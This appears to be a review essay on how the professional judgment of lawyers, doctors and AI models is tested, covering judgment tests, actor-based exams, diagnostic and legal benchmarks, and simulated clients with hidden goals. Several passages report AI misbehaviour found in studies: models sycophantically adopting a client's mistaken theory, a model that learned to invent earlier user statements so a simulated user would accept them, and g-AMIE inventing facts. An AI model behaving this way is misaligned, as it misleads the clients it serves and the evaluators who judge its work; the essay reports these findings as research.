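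Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck, a law professor and a psychologist at Berkeley, built a test of this kind for future lawyers. In one sample question, you and five other volunteers are near the end of a political campaign, and one of them has missed most of the meetings and not done his share of the work. You could ask him to come and finish it, ask the campaign director to speak to him, do the work yourself, divide it among the others, or meet with the others to agree on a plan. ABA Journal's *Study Finds No Racial Gap in LSAT Alternative Measuring Lawyer-Like Qualities* mentions another dilemma, about a top employee who left information off a job application.

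Shultz and Zedeck tested whether such answers predict how well lawyers do their work. They first interviewed lawyers, judges, clients and others to identify 26 factors that make a lawyer effective, including practical judgment, listening and negotiation. About 1,100 law-school graduates then took the new tests, and the researchers collected about 4,000 ratings of their work from supervisors, colleagues and the graduates themselves.

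The slides for Shultz and Zedeck's *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness* compare the results with scores on the LSAT, the standard US law-school admission test. LSAT scores predicted 8 of the 26 factors, with correlations no higher than 0.15, two of them negative. The situational judgment test predicted 24 factors, with correlations between 0.10 and the low 0.20s. The LSAT predicted first-year law-school grades much better than it predicted the factors, with a correlation of 0.42, and the new tests did not predict grades better than the LSAT.

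The judgment test predicted far more of what lawyers do than the LSAT did, but none of it strongly. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in lawyers' ratings, and 0.15 for about 2%. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the LSAT. Everyone in the study had been admitted to one of two law schools, so their LSAT scores probably varied less than those of all applicants, which weakens any correlation. The graduates also chose their own raters, and few people would nominate a supervisor who thought badly of their work.

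A questionnaire about the graduates' past behaviour did better than the judgment test, with correlations in the 0.20s and 0.30s for 24 factors. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be a record of its previous work.

Language models do well on situational judgment tests. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues compared five chatbots with 276 people and found that chatbots could do better (*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, 2024). Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro report that six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, a related ability, compared with 56% for people in the original studies (*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, 2025).

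These results don't show that the models have better professional judgment than people. Suppose a test question describes a junior lawyer who discovers, the night before a founder signs a contract, that it puts the founder's house at risk. The supervising partner isn't answering the phone. The lawyer can call the founder, email the partner and go to bed, or quietly rewrite the clause. Almost any current model would choose to call the founder. But the question already includes both the danger and the option to escalate, so it doesn't test whether the model would notice the danger or think of escalating.

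People's answers on such a test may reflect how they behave at work, which could be why their scores predict their ratings. A model's training data includes a lot of advice on workplace behaviour, so it may give the approved answer without acting on it. Shultz and Zedeck's correlations come from people. Before applying them to AI, someone would have to repeat the study with models, comparing their test answers with ratings of their actual work.

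Models also don't always give the approved answer. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes a person deciding whether to book a trip before a deal expires, though booking feels risky. Grok 4 advised booking immediately because life is short, while the people in the study preferred to wait. In a workplace crisis, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting fear to colleagues, again contradicting the human consensus. These disagreements are hand-picked, so they don't show how often models depart from what people would do.

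### Should a model agree with the experts?

All these tests assume that answering more like the experts is better. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) describe a case where it is hard to say whether that is true. They gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal in a war-crimes case, based on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experimenters varied whether the description of the defendant made him sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

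The judges' decisions depended much more on sympathy for the defendant than on precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make it behave more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to take sympathy into account. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

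The same GPT-4o answers score badly if the panel is the federal judges and well if it is the law students. If the standard is following precedent, they score better than the judges' answers.

Posner favours the judges. In an April 2026 lecture, he described a further experiment on choosing which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules correctly every time. He still saw the models' strict rule-following as a possible weakness, because law students are rigid in the same way. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. On this view, experienced judges depart from the rules because they have learned when following them would be unjust.

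The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds. Students are unqualified to be judges for many reasons, but their respect for precedent may not be a fault. Judges have more experience, but they seldom find out whether a decision was right, so they lack the feedback that makes expert intuition trustworthy. A defendant could also reasonably object if a less likeable man with the same legal case received a different result. The experiment spread 31 judges over four versions of one case, which is too few to show how judges in general weigh sympathy.

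Scoring by agreement with a panel is easier to defend when the question has a factual answer that is hard to obtain. Researchers could search hospital records for patients with weakness on one side and recent dental work, and count how many had an abscess. The panel's ratings are a substitute for that count. If a model disagreed with the panel and the records showed that the model was right, its answer should get credit, but a script concordance test would give it little or none.

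No record could establish how much a judge should care about a defendant's character. Researchers could instead ask the judges whether they would defend the influence of sympathy in a written opinion. If they would, a model that ignores sympathy may be missing something, but if they would be embarrassed by it, a model that matched them would be copying a bias. Posner doubts that judges' published reasons always match how they decide, so their answers might not settle the question either.

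## Simulated patients and clients

A script concordance question gives the examinee the important fact, such as the woman's dental work. To test whether a system would ask for it, researchers have an actor or a language model play a patient or client from a hidden script. The script sets out the person's circumstances and may specify which facts to mention at once and which to keep back until asked.

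### Exams with actors

Medical schools use actors in the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual format, in which students move through a series of stations, often 8 to 12, and meet an actor playing a patient with a different problem at each one. They have a set time to complete a task, such as taking a medical history, while an examiner marks them against a checklist or other scheme.

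A checklist is easy to mark consistently, but like the rubric for the founder's contract, it can reward someone who covers the minor points and misses the decisive one. An examiner giving an overall rating could mark that person down, but overall ratings vary more between examiners, and a confident manner can raise them. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, favour using both checklists and overall ratings.

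A single station gives little information about a student, since someone who handles chest pain well may be poor with rashes. If the scores on any two stations correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average over *n* stations is

$$R=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability rises as an exam adds stations. With a correlation of 0.2 between stations, one station has a reliability of 0.2 and ten have 0.71. An exam board that wanted 0.80 would need 16. Adding a second examiner to a station usually helps less than adding a station, because both examiners watch the student handle the same case.

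### AMIE and the patient actors

Google has used this format to compare physicians with AMIE, a research system for medical conversations. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025), actors played patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India. For each scenario, the actor had two text chats, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 primary care physicians. The order was random, and the actors did not know which was which. AMIE and the physician then each listed possible diagnoses and recommended tests, treatment and follow-up. Three specialists rated every consultation.

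AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. These ratings are not independent, because most of the scales concerned communication and empathy, and a rater who liked a conversation would probably score it well on many of them. AMIE's replies were also longer and more structured, which could have made them seem more caring. The specialists found no significant difference on two scales, one of which was whether the advice about escalation was appropriate.

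To find out why AMIE's diagnoses were better, the researchers then gave it the transcripts of the physicians' conversations and asked it for diagnoses. These were about as accurate as the ones it made from its own conversations, and more accurate than the physicians'. So AMIE was roughly as good as the physicians at asking questions and better at interpreting the answers. The researchers could have found much of that advantage with written cases instead of actors.

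The 20 physicians shared 159 scenarios, so each saw about eight patients. That is enough to compare AMIE with physicians as a group, but not enough to rank the physicians reliably. The physicians were also unused to consulting by live text chat. Only ten scenarios were designed around patients with no worrying new diagnosis, whereas much of primary care is ruling out disease.

Later studies addressed some of these limits. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) had actors upload skin photos, laboratory results and ECGs during the chat. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had actors return for two follow-up visits with new symptoms and test results. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95%, 96% and 98% of scenarios at the three visits, compared with 72%, 80% and 81%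 for 21 physicians. The gap was widest on whether the treatment advice was precise enough, with 96% for AMIE and 62% for the physicians at the first visit. A model can easily write out a dose and duration, which a busy physician might leave for the prescription.

Nagda and colleagues moved the consultations to video, which is more familiar to physicians. Ten physicians and AMIE each saw patients in 100 scenarios, and a separate panel of physicians rated them on overall scales and a 20-point checklist written for each case. AMIE earned 83% of the checklist points, and the physicians earned 68%. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians.

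The largest checklist gap was in observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% and the physicians 47%. AMIE guided patients through movements such as pressing on their own abdomen, while physicians often relied on questions. Nagda and colleagues say more research is needed on how useful these examinations are for the effort they take, so some of the points physicians lost may not reflect worse care. AMIE also made mistakes that the overall percentage doesn't show. It did not notice when one patient moved the left knee instead of the right, and in some cases it gave no advice about warning signs.

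The study also shows that empathy scores depend on who gives them. The physicians who watched the recordings rated AMIE higher, at 82% against 71%, but the actors in the conversations showed no significant preference. For building rapport, the actors leaned towards the physicians they had spoken to, even though those physicians had to keep their cameras off.

### When a physician must approve the advice

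In many countries, only a licensed professional may diagnose a patient or choose a treatment. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. A separate component checks each message and rewrites any that contain such advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician can edit both, then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

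A group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked through the same 60 scenarios as g-AMIE, under the same rule against giving individual advice. g-AMIE followed the rule in 90.0% of interviews, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 91.7%, and the physicians in 71.7%. The rule was unusual for physicians, who normally tell patients what they think, so their lower figure isn't evidence of poor practice.

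g-AMIE also covered 64.2% of the warning signs on a list for each case, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician would not be expected to ask about most of them. A doctor who quickly rules out a disease has no reason to ask about its other signs.

The supervising physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. But independent physicians judged the final decision appropriate in only 50% of g-AMIE's cases, most often objecting to how the supervisor had edited the notes. The edits failed to improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%.

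Supervisors did consistently correct facts that g-AMIE had invented. The independent physicians may also have disagreed with the supervisors about what a note is for, because some supervisors edited with billing or later care in mind. Still, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that supervision works, because a supervisor who approved every message without reading it would reach 100%.

The study tests whether g-AMIE warns the physician that a case is urgent, but not whether g-AMIE can tell which cases need a physician, because every case goes to one. In one example, g-AMIE's note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, and supervisors often had to add escalations to notes from all three groups.

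### Paying for each test

Actors are expensive, so other researchers use a model to release the case file in stages. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a benchmark at Microsoft from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system being tested starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A model called the gatekeeper reads the full file and reveals only what the system requests.

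At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the published case did not include a test result. This hinted that the test would not lead to the diagnosis, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a visit, and tests are priced at what a large US health system charged in 2023. These charges penalize a system for ordering every scan, just as precision penalizes a model for listing every disease. MAI-DxO, Microsoft's own system, has one model play five doctors with separate jobs: ranking the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, arguing against the leading diagnosis, objecting to expensive tests that would reveal little, and checking the panel's work.

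| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked whether he had swallowed any hand sanitiser, and he admitted it. A blood test then confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

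The physicians' 19.9% needs careful interpretation. All 21 were generalists, and they could not search the internet because the cases are online. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, though the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set. The benchmark also has no option to refer a patient. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer would normally show good judgment by sending the patient to a specialist, but the benchmark requires the doctor to name the cancer.

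Every patient in the benchmark is seriously ill, so it cannot measure how often a system wrongly diagnoses a rare disease in a healthy person. The gatekeeper is also not much like a real patient, because it answers in clinical language and never forgets or plays down a symptom. The newest models tested are from 2025, and later ones may well do better.

### Over 90% right and over 80% wrong

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for 21 models on 29 published teaching cases. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but all of them failed to produce an appropriate initial list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The paper's wording is slightly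 weaker, with failure rates for the lists "often exceeding 0.80".

Both results can be true because the models made the initial list from the patient's history and examination, but named the final diagnosis after seeing the test results. A poor list didn't affect what a model saw next, since every model received the same information at each stage. A real doctor who left the right disease off the list might never order the test that would reveal it.

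The scoring rule explains much of the rest. The model must select all the answers that apply, and it fails a question if it misses a correct answer or includes an incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it fails about 80% of the time. The same model would fail 15% of the time on a question that required one such judgment.

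Rao and colleagues also report average accuracy, which appears to give partial credit. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 overall across models. In a statistical analysis of individual questions, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for initial lists than for final diagnoses. This difference is a weakness, but it is far smaller than the gap of more than 70 points between the two failure rates.

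As in KWBench, a minor omission can reduce a score as much as a dangerous one. No doctors took the test, so it is unknown how many would have produced a perfect list. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some scores.

The study's overall measure, PrIME-LLM, is meant to reward models that do well at every stage. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy on five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon, then divide its area by that of a perfect pentagon. This works out as

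$$\text{score}=\frac{a_1a_2+a_2a_3+a_3a_4+a_4a_5+a_5a_1}{5}$$

where each *a* is the accuracy on one kind of question. A model with 88% on all five scores 0.774. A model with 70% on initial lists and on choosing tests, and 100% on the other three, has the same average but scores 0.778 if the two weak stages are neighbours on the chart. So the measure can slightly favour the unbalanced model. It spreads the models out mainly because it multiplies accuracies together, and it ranks them almost exactly as average accuracy does (a correlation of 0.98).

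### Clients who are wrong about their own case

Legal clients often have their own theory of what went wrong. A man may tell his lawyer that his employer has stolen his bonus, when the question is whether his contract promised him one. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such clients, using 461 published court cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under US law.

For each case, legal experts wrote two versions of about 12 facts. One version gives the client's beliefs in everyday language, and the other gives the court's findings. The two conflict for about 69% of the facts. A model playing the client receives only the client's version. The model playing the lawyer can exchange up to ten messages with the client before submitting a memo. A panel of three models then scores the memo using both versions and the experts' rubrics.

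| Score | What it measures | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact coverage | Facts collected, even if misinterpreted | 0.837 |
| Inquiry | Follow-up questions that experts considered necessary | 0.576 |
| Fact resolution | Facts treated correctly in light of the court record | 0.583 |
| Issue resolution | Legal points that the memo needed to address | 0.541 |
| Fidelity | Claims in the memo that the conversation supports | 0.934 |

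GPT-5.5's first two scores average 0.707 for gathering information, and its next two average 0.562 for legal reasoning. That was the best reasoning score of the 26 models in June 2026, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.546, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.472 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 0.440. LegalOne-8B, a small model built for law, came last with 0.076. The leaderboard includes no human lawyers, so it does not show whether 0.562 is poor by professional standards.

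The separate scores help show where a consultation went wrong. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but it scored 0.100 for resolving facts and zero for resolving issues. It accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid his wages. It did not first check whether a contract or company policy entitled him to the bonus, or whether a related company that later employed him was legally a different employer.

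Zhang and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. This form is hard for a client to detect because the memo is well organised and accurately reports what the client said. Checking for invented facts would not reveal it either, since Claude's fidelity score was perfect.

Each client has four versions: cooperative, dependent, withdrawn and adversarial. The facts stay the same, but the versions differ in how much the client volunteers and whether the client accepts or resists the lawyer's guidance. Models did worse with dependent clients, who defer to the lawyer and are unsure what matters, and with withdrawn clients, who give short or evasive answers. They had much less trouble with adversarial clients, perhaps because people who argue also supply information.

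One withdrawn client was evasive about a photo published online and the source of a report about it. Kimi K2.6 assumed that the report was false and that the person in the photo was identifiable, which made the case stronger than the client had described. A careful lawyer would have recorded both points as unknown and asked to see the photo and the report.

One objection to using the court's findings as the reference standard is that the court heard both sides and examined the evidence, while the model has one side's story and ten messages. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by having a second expert check that a lawyer could discover or infer each mistaken belief from the undisputed facts. But even a good lawyer cannot always predict what a court will find. All the cases also produced court opinions, so they may differ from the many disputes that people settle privately.

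### How realistic the simulated people are

A model playing a client is cheap and always available, but it tends to be too cooperative. In *PATIENTACT*, Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) describe simulated therapy clients who reveal painful memories too readily, accept the therapist's suggestions without resistance and resolve their main problem in one session. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients with depression, warns that this cooperation can raise the score of the system treating them.

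Two studies compared simulated users with real ones, though neither covered law or medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people, who worked through 165 tasks with AI agents, with 31 models playing the same role. The models were more cooperative and more alike than the people, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents therefore succeeded more often with the simulated users, which also gave them more favourable feedback.

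*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users can overestimate or underestimate how often agents succeed with real users. On tasks where agents succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded only 39.0% of the time with real users in the United States. But on the hardest tasks, where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with real ones. Researchers therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

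Sabour and colleagues tried to make simulated clients more guarded. Their client has a level of trust in the therapist, from 1 to 4, which rises or falls with each reply. When trust is low, the client will talk about trouble getting out of bed, but it will discuss a childhood rejection only when trust is higher. If the therapist asks too soon, the client may go quiet, change the subject or push back. Experts and language models both judged that these clients behaved more realistically than earlier ones.

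DLawBench's four manners are a simpler remedy. People who read conversation extracts identified the intended manner 96.9% of the time. This shows that the model followed its instructions, but an exaggerated version of a withdrawn client would be just as easy to recognise. Real clients also change manner during a conversation. For example, a client may talk freely about money and then go silent about a marriage.

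Another risk is favouritism when similar models play several parts. In Microsoft's benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini was the gatekeeper and o3 was the judge, and the best results came from a system running o3. Physicians rechecked 112 of the judge's decisions and disagreed with five. In four of the five, the judge had been too strict, so there was little sign of favouritism. DLawBench uses judges from three companies and excludes any judge made by the same company as the model being scored. Legal experts agreed with the panel on 95.5% of the rubric items they checked.

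Neither precaution helps when the simulated client and lawyer treat the same facts as important. Suppose one model plays a founder from a script that mentions her house, and another, playing her lawyer, asks only whether she has any concerns. The simulated founder might bring up the house because the model playing her picks it out as relevant, and the lawyer would get credit for finding out. A real founder who didn't know that the contract put her house at risk would have no reason to mention it.

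Researchers could check for this by replacing the lawyer with a program that only replies "Please go on". If that program obtained 60% of the hidden facts, a system that obtained 70% would have shown little skill at asking questions.

Actors avoid some of these problems, but they also differ from ordinary patients. In the first version of Google's study, the actors were medical students, doctors in training and nurse practitioners, who know which details a doctor needs, whereas a frightened patient might describe a heart attack as indigestion. When Tu and colleagues tested AMIE with a range of simulated patients, its diagnoses were less accurate for those with low English literacy, a group that actors with medical training are unlikely to represent well.

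## Testing whether advice serves goals the client has not stated

A simulated client's script can hide what the client wants as well as what has happened to them. Lawyers need to find out what a client wants because the client chooses the goal. Rule 1.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most US states base their conduct rules, requires a lawyer to follow the client's decisions about objectives and to consult the client about how to pursue them. The client also decides whether to settle, according to the text in the association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021). An official comment from the Minnesota Legislature gives the client "ultimate authority" over the purposes of the work, within the limits of the law and the lawyer's professional obligations.

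Rule 2.1 in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) allows a lawyer's advice to also cover moral, economic, social and political factors. According to a comment there, honest advice often involves facts a client would rather not face. The American Inns of Court's *The Lawyer as Advisor on "Other Considerations"* quotes commentary that requires a lawyer to give this wider advice when the duty of care calls for it. So a lawyer may tell the woman suing her brother that she might lose contact with his children, but she decides whether the inheritance is worth that risk.

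In medicine, shared decision-making has a similar purpose. The doctor explains the options and their likely benefits and harms, the patient explains what matters to them, and they choose together. A doctor who doesn't know what matters to the patient can make the right diagnosis and recommend an effective treatment that the patient would not have chosen. For many women with early breast cancer, removing the lump and giving radiotherapy offers about the same chance of survival as removing the breast. A surgeon graded against an answer key would get full marks for recommending either treatment, even without asking the patient which she preferred.

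### The same offer to two sellers

Researchers can test whether advice serves unstated goals in three main ways. They can give a simulated client a hidden profile of preferences and count how many the model discovers or satisfies. They can have two clients in different circumstances make the same request and check whether the advice differs. Or they can ask clients afterwards whether the advice served them.

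Suppose two matched clients, both furniture makers, have each sold $100,000 of chairs to a hotel chain, which calls the chairs faulty and refuses to pay. The chain offers each seller $60,000 within a week if she signs a public statement that her chairs were substandard. Both ask a model whether to accept. A trial would take 18 months, cost each seller $15,000 in legal fees, and give her a 70% chance of winning the full amount. Going to trial is therefore worth $55,000 on average (0.7 × $100,000 − $15,000), so on money alone both should accept.

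The first seller's accounts show that she can't pay next month's wages, so she should probably take the money. The second has plenty of cash, but her emails show that she is bidding for work from three other hotels, which would read the statement. She should probably refuse, or offer to take $50,000 without the statement. Neither seller mentions any of this in her question.

A model that always recommended accepting the offer would be right for half the sellers. If the test gives credit only when the advice to both sellers in a pair is right, that model would score zero, and a model that chose at random between accepting and refusing would get a quarter of the pairs right. Experts would still have to confirm that the two sellers need different advice.

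*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used a related design for questions about health and money. Professionals invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions without knowing who was asking. Another model then rated how safe each answer was, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. The answers scored about 5 out of 7 for the generic user and 3 for highly vulnerable clients.

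The models had no information about whom they were advising, and the researchers did not formally check the judge's ratings against human experts. But including as many as five facts about the client in the question did not fully close the gap. Whoever scores the advice therefore needs to know the client's circumstances, even if the model was not given them.

### Clients with hidden preferences

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models as travel agents for simulated clients who reveal their preferences gradually. A client might begin by asking for a flight and a hotel. If the model asks about the flight, the client mentions a tightly packed schedule, and the model has to infer that they want to fly direct. If the conversation makes no progress for several turns, the client volunteers a hint. The model chooses one option for each part of the trip. The best option earns 1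 point, any other that meets all the preferences earns 0.8, and the rest earn nothing.

GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.329, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.317 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 0.307. GPT-4o found an acceptable option 36% of the time, compared with about 17% to 20% for choosing at random. Claude Sonnet 4 drew out the most preferences by asking, 26% of the total, but came third, so finding out what a client wants and using that information seem to be partly separate skills.

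When the researchers let models submit several options and counted only the best one, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.710, even though the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. A model that offers enough options can satisfy a client whose preferences it hasn't uncovered, so a test of this kind should limit the number of answers. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

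Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, had simulated people ask questions from ten existing benchmarks, including a medical exam. Each person cared about certain features of the explanation, such as how technical or reassuring it was, but revealed this only when asked. The researchers compared a generic reply, a reply written after the model had asked questions, and a reply written with the full profile. The score is

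$$100\times\frac{A_{\text{asked}}-A_{\text{generic}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{generic}}}$$

where each *A* measures how well a reply fits the person's preferences. If the generic reply gets 3.0 out of 5, the reply after questions 3.2 and the reply with the full profile 4.0, the model scores 20.

The score was negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, meaning that trying to tailor the reply made it fit worse. Models could take five turns but asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. Tailoring also reduced accuracy, from 65.2% for generic replies to 60.1% for replies given after asking questions. But the hidden preferences were about communication, and a lawyer who learned that the founder likes short answers still wouldn't know whether she would give up the deal to protect her house.

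Simulated clients can also make these tests too easy. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a model that learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. The paper therefore relies on users who answer briefly and volunteer nothing.

Real clients may not know which facts to volunteer. In *LexPilot* (2026), 16 students read about a civil case and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. The eight without legal training included 68.1% of the key details, compared with 86.6% for the eight law students, in messages of similar length. The DLawBench results showed that models also get less information from clients who defer to them or say little.

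A good hidden profile also includes irrelevant details. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) gives each simulated user 27 attributes, some of which look personal but never affect which option is best. The researchers set the value of every attribute and a penalty for each question, so they can calculate whether a question was worth asking.

### What people leave out of a request

Some goals are so ordinary that people don't think to mention them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models as assistants on a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the AirPods is not enough, because the phone is set to stereo and the sound is much louder on one side. In another, a user asks the assistant to delete old documents to free up space, but expects it to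 keep any without a backup.

GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every criterion in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, but its successor, GPT-5.1, passed only 20.5%. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so these figures do not measure how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use. The models were also not allowed to ask the user questions.

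*π-Bench* (2026) lets the model ask the user questions. Its simulated users include a law trainee and a pharmacist, and its 100 tasks contain 524 hidden intents, such as a file format the user chose in an earlier session. A model gets credit for acting on an intent unprompted or for asking a question that brings it out, but not if the user has to state it without being asked. A separate checklist scores the finished work.

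GPT-5.4 dealt with the largest share of the hidden intents, 67.0%, though only 56.9% for the law trainee. It also played the users and graded the open-ended work, which could have helped it. On tasks that involved managing a legal matter and handing it over, the models completed 84.1% of the checklist on average but dealt with only 38.1% of the hidden intents. They often drafted the document and left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up work. The finished work could still score well because the simulated user eventually supplied whatever the model had missed, which a real client could not do without knowing it was missing.

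Guidance on what to ask about can help an AI system uncover considerably more of a client's unstated goals. In *From Chat to Interview* (2026), ordinary prompting uncovered less than 1% of software clients' unstated requirements about style, while a system with a structured guide to possible requirements uncovered 55%. A law firm might get some of the same benefit from a good intake form.

### Ratings afterwards, and comfort in place of help

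If clients rate the advice afterwards, evaluators don't have to guess what they wanted. But clients can't mark down advice for missing an option they never heard about, and their opinions may change. The second seller might be relieved on the day she signs the statement and regret signing it when she loses a contract. Medical researchers sometimes ask patients months later whether they regret a decision, which captures changes of opinion but makes it harder to separate good advice from good luck.

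A client may also give a high rating to a reply that was kind but not very useful. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, measured how often models give such replies. Their Goal Displacement Benchmark has 230 requests for advice on subjects such as health, money, law and parenting. Some contain a hard constraint, a fact that makes the obvious answer wrong, such as an eligibility cutoff. Some express distress, some do both and some do neither.

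Raters apply a deletion test, in which they mentally remove every sentence that only comforts or encourages, then judge whether the rest is still a complete reply. Suppose someone has lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply could sympathise, then tell them to file for unemployment benefits today, work out their monthly spending and check their health insurance. It passes because the practical steps remain. A reply that tells them to take time to process the news and lean on friends fails because almost nothing is left.

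Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 replies from 18 models without knowing which model had written them. On the 130 requests with a constraint, failure rates ranged from 0% for five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B. More capable models generally failed less often. The correlation between a model's failure rate and its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was −0.706. GPT-4o was an exception, failing 17.0% of the time despite a high rating.

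The opposite failure is to offer solutions when someone wants comfort. On 35 requests from people who were upset and wanted only support, models did this in 0% to 41.9% of replies. DeepSeek-V3 never failed on the requests with constraints, but it offered unwanted solutions in 22.9% of its replies to people who wanted support. Larger open models made this mistake only slightly less often than small ones (25.7% against 31.7%).

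The benchmark scores a reply against the goal the person stated. The person overlooks a constraint, so the benchmark tests whether a model will help someone whose plan has a problem, but not whether it can discover a goal they haven't stated. The failure rates also leave out one serious mistake. A detailed plan for claiming a benefit the person can't get could pass the deletion test, because it contains plenty of practical advice. A separate score records whether the reply dealt with the constraint.

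The benchmark's creators wrote the requests and scored the replies themselves, but two outside raters agreed closely with their scores for how far replies offered comfort instead of help (weighted kappa of 0.82 on a sample of 191 replies). Two LLM judges agreed much less with the outside raters, at 0.49, so this test still needs human scoring.

### When a guess becomes presumption

The main objection to rewarding models for inferring goals is that they may start deciding what people want. A lawyer who turned down the $60,000 on the assumption that the second seller cared most about her reputation would break Rule 1.2 even if the assumption was correct. If it was wrong because the seller was planning to retire, it could also cost her the money.

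Models often rely on stored preferences that don't apply to a request. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. When a stored preference was irrelevant, people recognised this 86% of the time and four models did so 6 to 38% of the time, even though the prompt told the models to check. The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that more capable models are worse at this. With several irrelevant preferences, GPT-5 scored 0% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 12%, but with just one, Qwen2.5-7B did worst.

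A preference can also be real but uncertain. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who prefers savoury food but later mentions exploring local bakeries. When a preference was clear, people favoured a reply that acted on it 90.4% of the time. When it was uncertain, they favoured such a reply 8.5% of the time, and most of their other choices were split almost evenly between asking for more information, checking whether the preference still held, and offering options. The researchers therefore count acting on an uncertain preference as a failure, and eight models did so in 59% of their replies.

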